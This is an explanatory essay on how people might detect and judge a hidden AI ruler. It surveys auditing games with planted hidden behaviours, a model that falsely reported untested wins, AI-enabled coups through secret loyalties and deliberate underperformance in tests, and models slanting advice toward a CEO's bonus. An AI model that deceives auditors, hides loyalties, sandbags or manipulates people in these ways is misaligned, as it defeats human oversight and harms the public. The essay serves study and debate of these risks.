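Inspectors who could examine the AI systems themselves would not need an unsteered population for comparison. The easiest test is to ask an AI whether it has hidden aims. A ruler that cared about honesty might admit them, but a denial would be weak evidence that it had none.

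Researchers practise harder cases in auditing games, where one side trains a hidden behaviour into a model and the other side tries to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, a small example of a secret loyalty. Others gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. Many of the models at first confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An AI investigator then talked to each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

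| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a tool that pushed the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool did harm because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted its time on them.

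Looking inside a model sometimes helped a great deal. One model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. But the models that were hardest to investigate had learned their behaviour from examples and had the strongest training against confessing. The investigator succeeded with them in 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool raised its success rate by more than about 2 percentage points over conversation alone.

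These games may make auditing look easier than it would be in practice. The investigator knew there was something to find. The researchers also planted each behaviour with short, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that developed gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that work on planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

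Another method compares a model's internal activity with that of several reference models and looks for anything unusual. In controlled tests, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used it to find three planted aims, including promoting an invented dessert and defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and then suppressed all three completely. The method needs reference models that don't share the hidden aim. If every model in the world descended from the ruler, the ruler's aim would look normal, so the method has the same weakness as the opinion surveys.

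Developers also audit the models they release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. An early version of the model told a user that its new strategy for a computer game had won "decisively" in tests, while its internal activity indicated that it knew it had run none. In another case, the model spent many simulated months talking to someone who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, refusing to make the person's major decisions, but its internal activity suggested that it regarded the conversation as a graded exercise. Anthropic did not consider such cases signs of serious misalignment. The second case is more troubling for anyone inspecting a possible ruler, because a model's good behaviour in what looks like a test is weak evidence of how it would behave in power.

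Anthropic concedes that a clever enough model could fool its assessment, and that no feasible number of tests can reveal much about very rare behaviour. Its automated audit ran about 4,100 investigations on each model. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each investigation would have a 0.4% chance of appearing in the audit at all. If a ruler never needed to intervene, inspectors would have no behaviour to observe and would have to recognise its readiness to act from its internal activity alone.

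Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could let AI escape human control, such as strategic deception. They judged the overall case "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory. The studies cover models up to mid-2025, so some of this is out of date, but responsible researchers may never get much better evidence on the most dangerous tendencies. The review also left out cases in which people delegate decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee them. People could lose control in that way even if auditors found every model free of hidden goals.

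### Second opinions

Outside scrutiny sometimes reveals what a developer has missed. Anthropic reports that an outside partner, not its own tests, caught one of its models reading files beyond its test environment. Anthropic also used AI to search about 141,000 test records for unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering material for METR, staff found a set of relevant records that the search had missed, and these contained a further incident. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and suspected that some troubling behaviours remained undetected.

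AI systems could also inspect one another. If one auditor has a 22% chance of finding a hidden goal, ten auditors have a 92% chance that at least one of them will, if they fail independently. Ten copies of the same auditor might do no better than one. Anthropic had an older model, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of its assessment of Mythos 5.1. It called the draft accurate but pointed out some omissions. This second reading is useful, but both models come from the same company. Mythos 5.1 judged bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when told that a Claude model was responsible.

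To detect a ruler's subtle control, AI auditors would need different builders, different training and preferably different goals from the ruler's. People would also have to decide whom to believe when the auditors disagreed, and a persuasive ruler could lead them to choose wrongly.

### Living without AI, and disobeying it

A community that lived without AI could provide the missing comparison group. About 10,000 people would be enough to detect a one-point difference in opinion from everyone else, but people who choose to live without AI probably had different opinions to begin with. Choosing members by lottery from a pool of volunteers would remove that problem at the start. Separate communities would still drift apart over time, even if nobody steered them. If chance events move each one's opinion by half a point a year, two such communities will typically be about 7 points apart after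 a century.

A steady nudge of 0.2 points a year, with nothing to pull opinion back, would put the separate community and everyone else 20 points apart after a century. Slow steering therefore becomes easier to detect the longer it goes on, as long as the separate community survives and the ruler can't influence it. The ruler might influence it through prices, visitors or imported schoolbooks, or might leave it alone and encourage everyone else to think of its members as cranks.

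People could also disobey on purpose. A parliament might choose 20 decisions where a mistake would do little harm, follow the AI's advice on ten of them, and do the opposite on the other ten. If the AI was merely a good adviser, the ten defiant decisions might turn out badly, but most would still take effect. If all ten were undone, for example because a charity built a road that parliament had cancelled and two firms found another way to combine after it rejected their merger, someone would seem to be counteracting them. If decisions normally take effect four times in five, the chance that all ten would fail to do so by luck is about 1 in 10 million. Parliament should draw lots to choose which advice to defy, because a ruler like Asimov's Machines could allow for predictable disobedience.

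A ruler that noticed the experiment could let all ten decisions stand, since it might not care about roads or mergers. It would care about something like the first colony on another planet, but people can't make that decision ten times, and few parliaments would go against good advice on it just to see what happened.

### From knowing to acting

The Indian princes knew who made the final decisions in their states, but few of them could do anything about it. People who discovered a hidden ruler might be just as powerless. A few historians might have proof but be unable to convince anyone else. Even if most people privately believed the historians, each might keep quiet because nobody else seemed to believe them.

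*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they came to agree that they should. It lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and sorts them by whether people could undo them.

- Five would be almost impossible to reverse. One is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, because software is easy to copy and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Another is continued progress in methods, which lets developers build equally capable AI with less computing power each year.
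- Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of AI chips to places that nobody tracks, or society's growing dependence on AI.
- Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to admit one another's inspectors.

Governments could still act now, partly because few factories make advanced chips and most of those chips are in a small number of large data centres. But Barnett sees no clear "points of no return", and thinks people might recognise one only after passing it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early by tracking chips, requiring developers to report what their systems can do, and building enough trust between rival countries for them to check on one another.

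Barnett is writing about restraint before anything like a ruler exists. A ruler already in place could encourage people to depend on it, which would make restraint more harmful. If AI only advised the engineers who run a power grid, they could go back to working without it in an afternoon. If AI also ran the water supply and the hospitals, and no living engineer had ever managed a grid, switching it off might kill more people in the first winter than the ruler would harm in a century. People who knew all about their ruler could then have good reason to keep it. Knowing about the ruler would be enough to end its rule only if it accepted correction or chose to hand power back, and people could cope afterwards.

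### Safeguards to set up first

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests ways to keep humanity's options open, though he says they need more research. One is to give every major new law and institution an expiry date, so that it ends unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for definitive ones started five years later. The definitive agreements came into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

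MacAskill adds that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years. This would matter for AIs that think quickly. If an AI thought a thousand times faster than a person, it could do 20,000 years' worth of thinking in a 20-year term.

If an AI's mandate has an expiry date, the AI has to win each renewal, rather than just avoid a repeal as it would under a permanent mandate. But a superior persuader would expect to win. If people had a 5% chance of refusing each renewal, a 20-year mandate would have about an 8% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the chance of refusal were only 0.1%, the mandate would have about a 95% chance of lasting that long. An AI that ruled in secret would have no mandate to lose. At most, people could end the mandates of the AI systems it worked through, without knowing that it was using them.

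A stricter rule would make the AI stop for five years at the end of each term, whatever people wanted at the time. It would be harder to talk people out of this rule, but they could still repeal it, as several countries have repealed limits on how long their presidents may serve. If they made repeal impossible, people could no longer be talked into dropping the rule for bad reasons, but they also couldn't drop it for good ones, such as something they had learned since.

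People could get through such a pause only if they still knew how to govern. A country could require its ministries, hospitals and power companies to work without AI for a few weeks each year, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The exercises would also show how dependent it had become. A persuader could undermine them just by pointing out, truthfully, that they were expensive and that patients did worse while they lasted. If officials cut the exercises by 3% a year, half would be gone in 23 years, and no single cut would look like a decision to give up self-government.

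MacAskill would also delay some choices that are hard to undo, such as who may claim the resources of space. A ban on settling space is easier to enforce than a rule about persuasion, because launches are easy to see. But a ruler that wanted people to stay on Earth would welcome the ban. It would only have to persuade them to extend the delay every 20 years, and each extension would sound prudent. A delay that nobody could extend would prevent this, but people might then have to decide before they were ready.

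Slowing down AI development would leave more time to prepare these safeguards while people can still argue with AI on fairly equal terms. MacAskill thinks that a country or coalition with a large lead would have room to go more slowly, and that rivals could agree to limit things they can observe, such as how many power stations each builds in a year. For now, most of the persuasion against a slowdown would come from people who stand to gain from faster progress, although Barnett expects that AI companies may use their own systems to help.

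All these safeguards depend on people resisting arguments that are better than their own, so people may need an equally good persuader on their side. MacAskill wants citizens to have excellent AI advisers, and suggests an independent agency to rate models on accuracy and on whether they mislead people with true statements. He thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. One such adviser could be permanently assigned to argue against every extension of AI's power. It would lose the argument if it was weaker than the ruler, but if it was just as strong and had aims of its own, it might become a ruler itself. Its builders could try to prevent that by allowing it only to publish its arguments, but a superior persuader might be able to gain power through those arguments alone.

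## Is hidden rule wrong if the ruler means well?

A wise and kind ruler could still wrong people by making them depend on its goodwill and hiding this from them. Suppose a hidden superintelligence leaves people healthier, richer and more peaceful than they would otherwise have been, and will never turn on them. Philosophers disagree about whether these people would have any serious complaint. Both sides argue mostly from thought experiments, which can show that someone's beliefs conflict but can't measure how much freedom is worth.

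### The kind owner

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that if computers ever got control, people would survive "at their sufferance" and, with luck, might be kept as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that people should not want to be pets, even if their owner treats them well.

He relies on Philip Pettit's "republican" account of freedom. On a more familiar account, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Pettit thinks they must also be free from domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in the other's choices, and interference is arbitrary if the people it affects can't control it. A slave whose master never gives orders has negative liberty but is still dominated, because the master could start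 giving them at any time. A friend who locks up an alcoholic's drink at his request, and returns the key when he asks for it, doesn't dominate him. Domination can also change how people behave without any interference, as in Hamilton's example of someone who heaps praise on a bad-tempered partner to avoid a quarrel.

Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
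3. Anyone who can interfere in people's choices at will, and whom they can't stop, dominates them, however kindly it behaves.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.
5. So it would dominate people, as a kind owner dominates a pet.
6. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow thinks the fourth step would hold even if the AI always asked people what they wanted and listened to the answer. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify its actions in terms that citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it when they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people wouldn't satisfy him, because it could still harm them if it did want to. People would be free only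 if the AI were unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such an AI, or that it would count as truly intelligent if its designers had fixed what it could desire.

Another objection to the fourth step is that a machine can't dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. Hamilton discusses two philosophers, Sparks and Jayaram, who make this argument about algorithms. They add that an algorithm could even reduce domination by leaving officials less room for whim and prejudice. Their argument is plausible for a program that applies published tax rules, but less so for a superintelligent ruler, whose preferences decide which future people get. Sparks and Jayaram also accept that citizens need equal influence over the algorithm.

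Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough check for domination, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail it with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. If the ruler were hidden, people wouldn't have these worries, because they wouldn't know it existed, and they could still look their neighbours and ministers in the eye. But the test is reliable only if people have an accurate idea of where they stand. Secrecy removes the fear and flattery without reducing the ruler's power. So anyone who objects to domination only because it makes people fearful should prefer a hidden ruler to an open one.

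### The comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) points out that Sparrow's reasoning would also show that people should not want God to exist. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, which Swinburne takes to imply that God is perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life without permission, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. So anyone who wants God to exist, even an atheist, must reject some step of Sparrow's argument.

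Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and reduce their freedom, but he denies that they should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines two futures in which people use AI to transform themselves, become decadent, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the AI can't act against their interests, and they destroy or subjugate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something can still stop them when stopping them is right.

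Luck draws support from family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because a society that removed this power would also lose much of the care and intimacy that children need. She thinks parents should use the least dominating arrangement that still provides that care and intimacy. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children.

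The comparison with God is weaker than it looks. People can't choose whether God exists, but the builders of a superintelligence would choose to give it power over everyone else. Swinburne's God is also good by definition, whereas people would need evidence that an AI was good. Besides, some people would accept the conclusion and hope there is no God.

The two futures are harder for Sparrow to dismiss. But the AI in the second future protects aliens from people, much as the law protects people from murderers. Few citizens think freedom includes a right to murder. The example gives much less support to a ruler that keeps people on Earth because it thinks they would be happier there.

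Sparrow and Luck disagree less than their titles suggest. Sparrow accepts that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate them. Their dispute over the first step depends largely on whether people could prevent the worst outcomes by means they control. People would gain nothing from domination if courts, treaties and AIs they could switch off would stop the attack on the aliens. But if only a superintelligence beyond their control could stop it, Luck has the stronger argument, at least from the aliens' point of view.

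### Does knowing best give anyone a right to rule?

A ruler could make people better off and still have no right to rule them. The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by those who know best "guardianship", and objected that it requires more knowledge and virtue than any group of people has. The philosopher Jason Brennan is more sympathetic to rule by the competent, and argues that voters know so little about politics that restricting who takes part would be justified. A superintelligence would be the extreme case for Brennan's view, and it might have the knowledge Dahl thought nobody could have. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks which theories of legitimate government still work when the ruler is that much more able than the ruled.

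If the ruler is wise and kind, Dahl's practical objection disappears. But Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the assumption that knowing better gives someone the right to command. A dentist may know that a patient should stop eating sugar, but that doesn't give her the right to lock his kitchen. A superintelligence's greater ability therefore strengthens the case for listening to it, but doesn't settle whether it may rule.

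Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to such a ruler. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act better on reasons they already have. A hiker in thick fog who wants to get down the mountain alive will do better to follow a guide than to guess. She doesn't have to understand how the guide chooses the path, as long as she can find out whether earlier parties got down safely.

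Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI, but doubts that people could judge a superintelligence's record independently. Its actions would change so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, so people couldn't check a claim that it had prevented twelve wars. It could also foresee which statistics people would use to judge it, and influence those statistics. People might even need its help to work out whether the statistics measured what they cared about.

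A simpler reason Raz's theory fits a hidden ruler badly is that such a ruler gives no directives. The hiker decides to follow her guide, but a woman who stays on Earth because launch licences take nine years hasn't decided to follow anyone, even if staying is good for her.

John Rawls set a different standard, under which political power is legitimate only if those who use it can justify the basic rules to all reasonable citizens in terms they could accept. Rost describes two ways a superintelligence might fail to meet this standard. Its reasoning could be opaque because people lack the tools to see it, which better tools might solve. Or it could be incomprehensible, so that no human could follow it even with full access. Rost expects incomprehensibility, because an AI would lose much of its advantage if it used only reasoning that people could follow.

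That seems too pessimistic for some decisions. A hard puzzle can take days to solve and a minute to check, and a superintelligence might find many policies that people could check in the same way. But people couldn't easily check a plan whose benefits would appear in 400 years, or a judgement about whether copied minds should vote.

Rost also argues that the usual checks on power would fail together. Members of parliament may not follow all of a central bank's reasoning, but they can still question its governor and replace her. Under a superintelligence, these checks would all depend on the same ability to understand what the ruler is doing, so one bad decision could get past all of them, as it might get past ten copies of one AI auditor.

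Rost applied six tests to an imaginary superintelligence that rules openly within a limited mandate, which people can override and must regularly renew. It failed four of them in ways that better technology alone wouldn't fix. Better institutions might keep its powers from spreading and remove the danger of relying on a single system. Fixing the other two failures, domination and the lack of reasons that citizens could assess, would require new political theory. A hidden ruler would do worse, since people can't override a ruler or renew a mandate they don't know about.

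The tests come from democratic and republican thought, so a ruler beyond democratic control was always likely to do badly on them. Rost accepts that someone might construct a more permissive theory. It would have to base legitimacy on something other than reasons citizens can follow, perhaps on results alone. It would also need a barrier to arbitrary interference that held however able the ruler was, and it would have to show how to keep the checks from failing together.

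### Government House

Most of these objections apply to open rule as well. The classic argument about secrecy itself concerns utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted that on this view it may be right to do in private what it would be wrong to recommend in public. He also thought it might be best if most people rejected some utilitarian conclusions, or never learned the theory.

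Bernard Williams used the term "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, for an arrangement in which a few people know the real reasons for the rules and everyone else lives by them. In *The point of view of the universe*, an essay on Sidgwick, Williams (2009) traced the problem to a gap between the impartial theory that justifies people's conduct and the attachments that make them who they are. Under a hidden superintelligence, people would not even know that they had a ruler.

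Rawls's publicity condition would rule out hidden rule, even by a well-meaning ruler. It requires principles of justice that everyone could accept knowing that everyone else accepted them too. However, Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that publicity is an unreasonable test for moral theories. Most theories, including common-sense morality, tell people to prevent a disaster if they can do so with little sacrifice. If the only way to prevent one would also make everyone stop believing in common-sense morality, common-sense morality would still require people to take it. So even the weakest form of the publicity condition, which rejects any theory that could ever require everyone to abandon it, would reject common-sense morality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick's view that it is sometimes right to do secretly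 what would be wrong to do openly.

These arguments show that secrecy can be right in an emergency, but they don't justify centuries of hidden rule. In Eggleston's example, the disaster is much worse than any alternative. A ruler that relied on the example would have to show that revealing itself would be a disaster in every generation. People can also set a stricter standard for power than for belief. Someone might accept that the true moral theory may be one that few people should know, and still insist that nobody govern her in secret.

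Publicity allows a ruler to keep some of its acts secret. Patients in a drug trial agree that some of them will get a placebo, but they aren't told which ones. A police force can announce that it uses undercover officers without naming them. Similarly, people could authorise a superintelligence to prevent wars by secret means, on condition that it opened its records after 30 years. They would then know that they had a ruler and roughly what it was allowed to do. A ruler that refused these terms would have to justify hiding its existence as well as its methods.

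### What makes manipulation wrong

A ruler might manipulate people without deceiving anyone. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow compares moral education with drugs that change how people feel and behave. A teacher addresses her pupil as someone who can reason. She must be ready to justify what she teaches and to change her mind if the pupil has a better argument. Someone who secretly drugs the pupil treats him as an object to adjust, and needs to ask only whether the drug works. Sparrow thinks this difference would matter even if the lesson and the drug had the same effect on the brain.

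Suppose a girl comes to believe that space is a place for robots. If she learned this from a teacher, she can ask why, and she might win the argument. If a hidden ruler arranged her stories and games to make her believe it, she doesn't know there is anyone to ask. A kind ruler could partly make up for this by reading what people write and changing its plans when they make a good point. People would then have some influence, but they couldn't tell whether the ruler had listened, or make it listen.

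In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2016) make a stronger case for changing minds without people noticing. They defend their "God Machine", a thought experiment about a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes his mind or makes him forget the plan, and he notices nothing. It leaves people free to commit lesser wrongs such as petty theft and tax evasion.

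The philosopher John Harris criticised an earlier version of the idea, a device in the brain that steps in only when someone is about to choose wrongly. He compared it to a locked room, which a woman isn't free to leave even if she doesn't know about the lock. Persson and Savulescu answer that if she stays because she wants to, she stays freely. They think the freedom lost by the few people the machine does stop matters far less than the harm to their victims. They also wonder why billions of people are comfortable with a God who reads their thoughts but would object to a machine that did.

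Harris replies in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong, rather than happening to do no evil. Pugh (2017) observes in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that critics like Harris must still explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than the good of people acting rightly. A murder victim's family might find it hard to accept that the murderer's freedom to kill was worth more than preventing the murder.

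Sparrow objects that a machine that can change people's minds about murder could change them about anything, so it dominates even people whose minds it never changes. This objection doesn't depend on wrongdoing having value. Similarly, the woman who stays in the locked room chooses freely and can take credit for her choice, but whoever holds the key still has power over her.

Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. But they would make some rules permanent, such as the ban on killing innocent people, and if members were about to vote to change one, the machine would interfere with the vote. The assembly would control the machine only where the machine allowed it to. This limit may be reasonable if it ends murder, but it would be much harder to justify if the permanent rules covered how many children people had or whether they could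 leave the Earth.

### Would knowing spoil the benefit?

Defenders of secrecy often argue that people would lose the benefit if they knew about it. For example, Crutchfield (2021) argues in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* that everyone should unknowingly receive moral enhancement, a drug or other biological treatment that makes people morally better. As Austin-Eames (2023) explains in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, Crutchfield expects that secrecy would lead fewer people to avoid the treatment, which would reduce the risk that someone causes a catastrophe. It would also spare people who would hate the treatment the suffering of knowing about it.

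Austin-Eames replies that the first benefit might be small, and compares the plan to disguising Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. Only about 3% of people in the UK refused a Covid vaccine in the summer of 2021, so a disguise could have reached few extra people, and its discovery might have badly damaged trust. To put the trade-off more generally, let s be the share of a policy's yearly benefit that openness would lose, q the chance of exposure each year, and L the damage from exposure, measured in years of the policy's benefit. Secrecy is worthwhile on average only if

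s > qL

If s is 3% and q is 0.1%, secrecy does more harm than good once exposure would wipe out more than 30 years of benefit. This is a serious objection to secrecy by human governments, which often leak. But it weakens as the ruler gets better at keeping secrets, and a superintelligence might reduce q almost to zero.

The second benefit, sparing people distress, is also uncertain. Austin-Eames suggests that many people might be glad to learn that they and their neighbours were becoming kinder. Doctors, too, were once confident that people were better off not knowing. In a survey that the psychiatrist Donald Oken published in 1961, about 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers put the same questions to doctors in Rochester, New York, in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Treatments had improved by then, so the change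 doesn't prove that the earlier doctors were wrong about their own patients. But it shows how quickly a profession can abandon such a confident belief. A superintelligence would predict people's reactions far better than those doctors did. It would also have more to gain from secrecy, which gives people another reason to want its prediction checked.

Austin-Eames also objects that people can dissent only from a programme they know about, and this objection would stand even if the prediction were right. It doesn't weaken as the ruler gets better at hiding, because successfully keeping the programme secret prevents distress among people who would have refused, but also removes their chance to refuse.

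### When the loss might be worth it

People might reasonably accept hidden rule if every alternative were worse. Price and Vold fear that AI overlords could confine people to a "well-curated moral zoo" without their noticing, but they also point out that losing the freedom to do wrong isn't always bad. Nobody should regret that people are no longer allowed to keep slaves or send children to work in factories. People ended these practices partly through public argument, which took generations. A hidden ruler might have ended them sooner, and slaves would have cared little about who freed them.

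A simple comparison shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the chance that people who govern themselves avoid catastrophe, and k the chance that the ruler is as good as it seems. Let f be the share of a good future's value that people lose by living under hidden rule. If a catastrophe and a bad ruler are both worth nothing, and a good ruler always prevents catastrophe, hidden rule is better when

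k(1 − f) > p

The table gives the largest loss of value that would be worth accepting.

| Chance that self-government avoids catastrophe | If the ruler is 95% likely to be good | If it is 70% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | None |
| 50% | 47% | 29% |
| 30% | 68% | 57% |

So the case for hidden rule is strong only if self-government is very dangerous or freedom matters little. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's complaint about the Culture would set f high even under a perfect ruler. Bentham's Bulldog, who wants to hand decisions to morally reflective AIs, expects people left to themselves to make grave moral mistakes. He might therefore count many self-governed futures as failures and set p low. People who had grown up under the ruler couldn't settle the value of f, because the ruler might have taught them not to miss their freedom.

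The comparison also leaves out open rule, which people might find easier to accept and could at least argue with. Someone who defends hidden rule therefore has to show all of the following:

1. People who governed themselves, with the help of AI they could control, would probably do much worse.
2. No less dominating arrangement would protect them well enough, such as an AI that could prevent only wars and plagues.
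3. The ruler is good, on evidence that doesn't depend on its own word.
4. People would lose more from learning about the ruler than they would gain.
5. All this will remain true for as long as the ruler stays in power.

The third point is especially difficult if the ruler is hidden from the start. Most people can't examine a ruler they have never heard of, so only its builders could check its character before it took power, and they would be deciding for everyone else.

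## How does it compare with a few people holding power through AI?

The builders of a superintelligence might also keep its power for themselves. Researchers have studied this danger more closely than hidden rule by an AI, perhaps because it is easier to imagine, since the AI only has to obey its owners and there have always been people who want to rule. Both dangers arise because AI could let a ruler govern without other people's cooperation. But the rulers would want different things and lose power in different ways, and some protections against one danger make the other more likely. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so the case rests mostly on argument, with some support from history and from recent experiments on whom today's models favour.

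### How AI could replace a dictator's supporters

Stalin could not have arrested his enemies by himself. Dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or warn its victims. Mature democracies hardly ever have coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this protection.

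A leader could openly build an AI workforce that obeys him alone. He would have respectable arguments for it, since a head of state is often commander-in-chief and armed robots have to take orders from someone. If designers trained the robots to obey both him and the law without specifying which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order. In a war scare, there might not be time to decide which should take priority.

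An AI could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Planting one in a leading model today would take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. But once AI did most of a company's research, the chief executive would not need any human engineer to join the plot. He could order the AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy robots that ran on one of them.

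A few people might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's. If it were superhuman at hacking, they could use it to take over an army's existing robots. If it were also superhuman at designing weapons, they could build their own force in automated factories, without employees who might report them. They could hide this advantage by telling the AI to do badly in official tests.

A rough calculation shows how much the need for supporters protects against a coup. Suppose a coup requires 500 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.7%. If AI does the work of all but five of them, that chance rises to about 95%.

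Real soldiers don't decide independently. According to research that *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on, they look for signs of who is in control before they decide whether to comply. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because the rest of the army stood aside. AI could also help plotters appear to be in control. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers take strategic advice from the same AI. A handful of plotters hack it and use it to tell the whole army at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

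### Power without a coup

A small group might be able to use AI to take power without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's December 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours, bases its argument on automation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to find enough people who think it at least acceptable. With enough AI workers, a few people could do it by themselves. They could then gain political control by seizing institutions, becoming so rich that institutions stopped mattering, or interfering with what everyone else could know.

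In the extreme, one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company began with 1% of world output and doubled its output every year, while everyone else's grew by 3% a year, it would produce more than half of the total after 7 years and 99% after 14. Long before then, rivals would probably copy its technology or a government would try to break it up. 80,000 Hours calls such routes to power "quite speculative".

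*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a lead can also widen when everyone follows the same growth path, if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose an economy's size is proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of years until its growth would in theory become infinite. A country with 10 years left is 10% larger than one with 11. Nine years later, they have one and two years left, and the leader is twice as large. Real growth would hit limits before becoming infinite, but the lead might already be decisive by then.

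Parts of the AI industry are already concentrated. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC made around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity. These companies still depend on one another, on their employees and on governments, so a large market share falls far short of political control.

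Hadshar calls interference with what people can know "the least well-studied" of the three paths. Companies could keep their most capable models secret. Events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI advisers might favour their makers, and lobbyists could design a separate campaign for every member of a legislature. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that the habits of journalists and Supreme Court judges might matter more than the general public's, because these two groups are more important checks on power.

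The interviewer objected that people don't trust AI and would expect a chatbot to be biased about its maker. Hadshar agreed that very bad AI advice might do little harm, since people would stop using it. She worries more about advice that is good enough to rely on and only slightly slanted. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

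This path leads to something much like subtle control. In a fictional scenario in the profile, executives of the leading AI company supply the systems that draft and evaluate a government council's proposals and determine what its members see. By 2035 the executives could seize the council, but they don't need to, because "thousands of subtle nudges" already produce the decisions they want. The public would find it hard to tell this apart from rule by a hidden superintelligence.

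### Whom do today's models favour?

Today's models sometimes favour a particular person without being told to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on research or marketing. Cutting would raise profits now but harm the company later. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profits reached $9.8 million. Without the cut, the company was on course to reach that target in some trials and to miss it by $30,000 in others. The researchers told every model to be objective, but varied whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

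| The model reported to | Extra share of the budget it recommended cutting when the bonus was at stake |
|---|---|
| The chief executive | 8.1 percentage points |
| The outside auditor | 4.3 points |
| The board | 3.5 points |

This pattern disappeared when the spending didn't affect the bonus. In a follow-up with four of the models, all reporting to the chief executive, the extra cut was 12.2 points if the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2 if it was a colleague's. One model noted privately that the bonus "should not be the primary driver", then recommended ending the research in a message to the chief executive that didn't mention the bonus.

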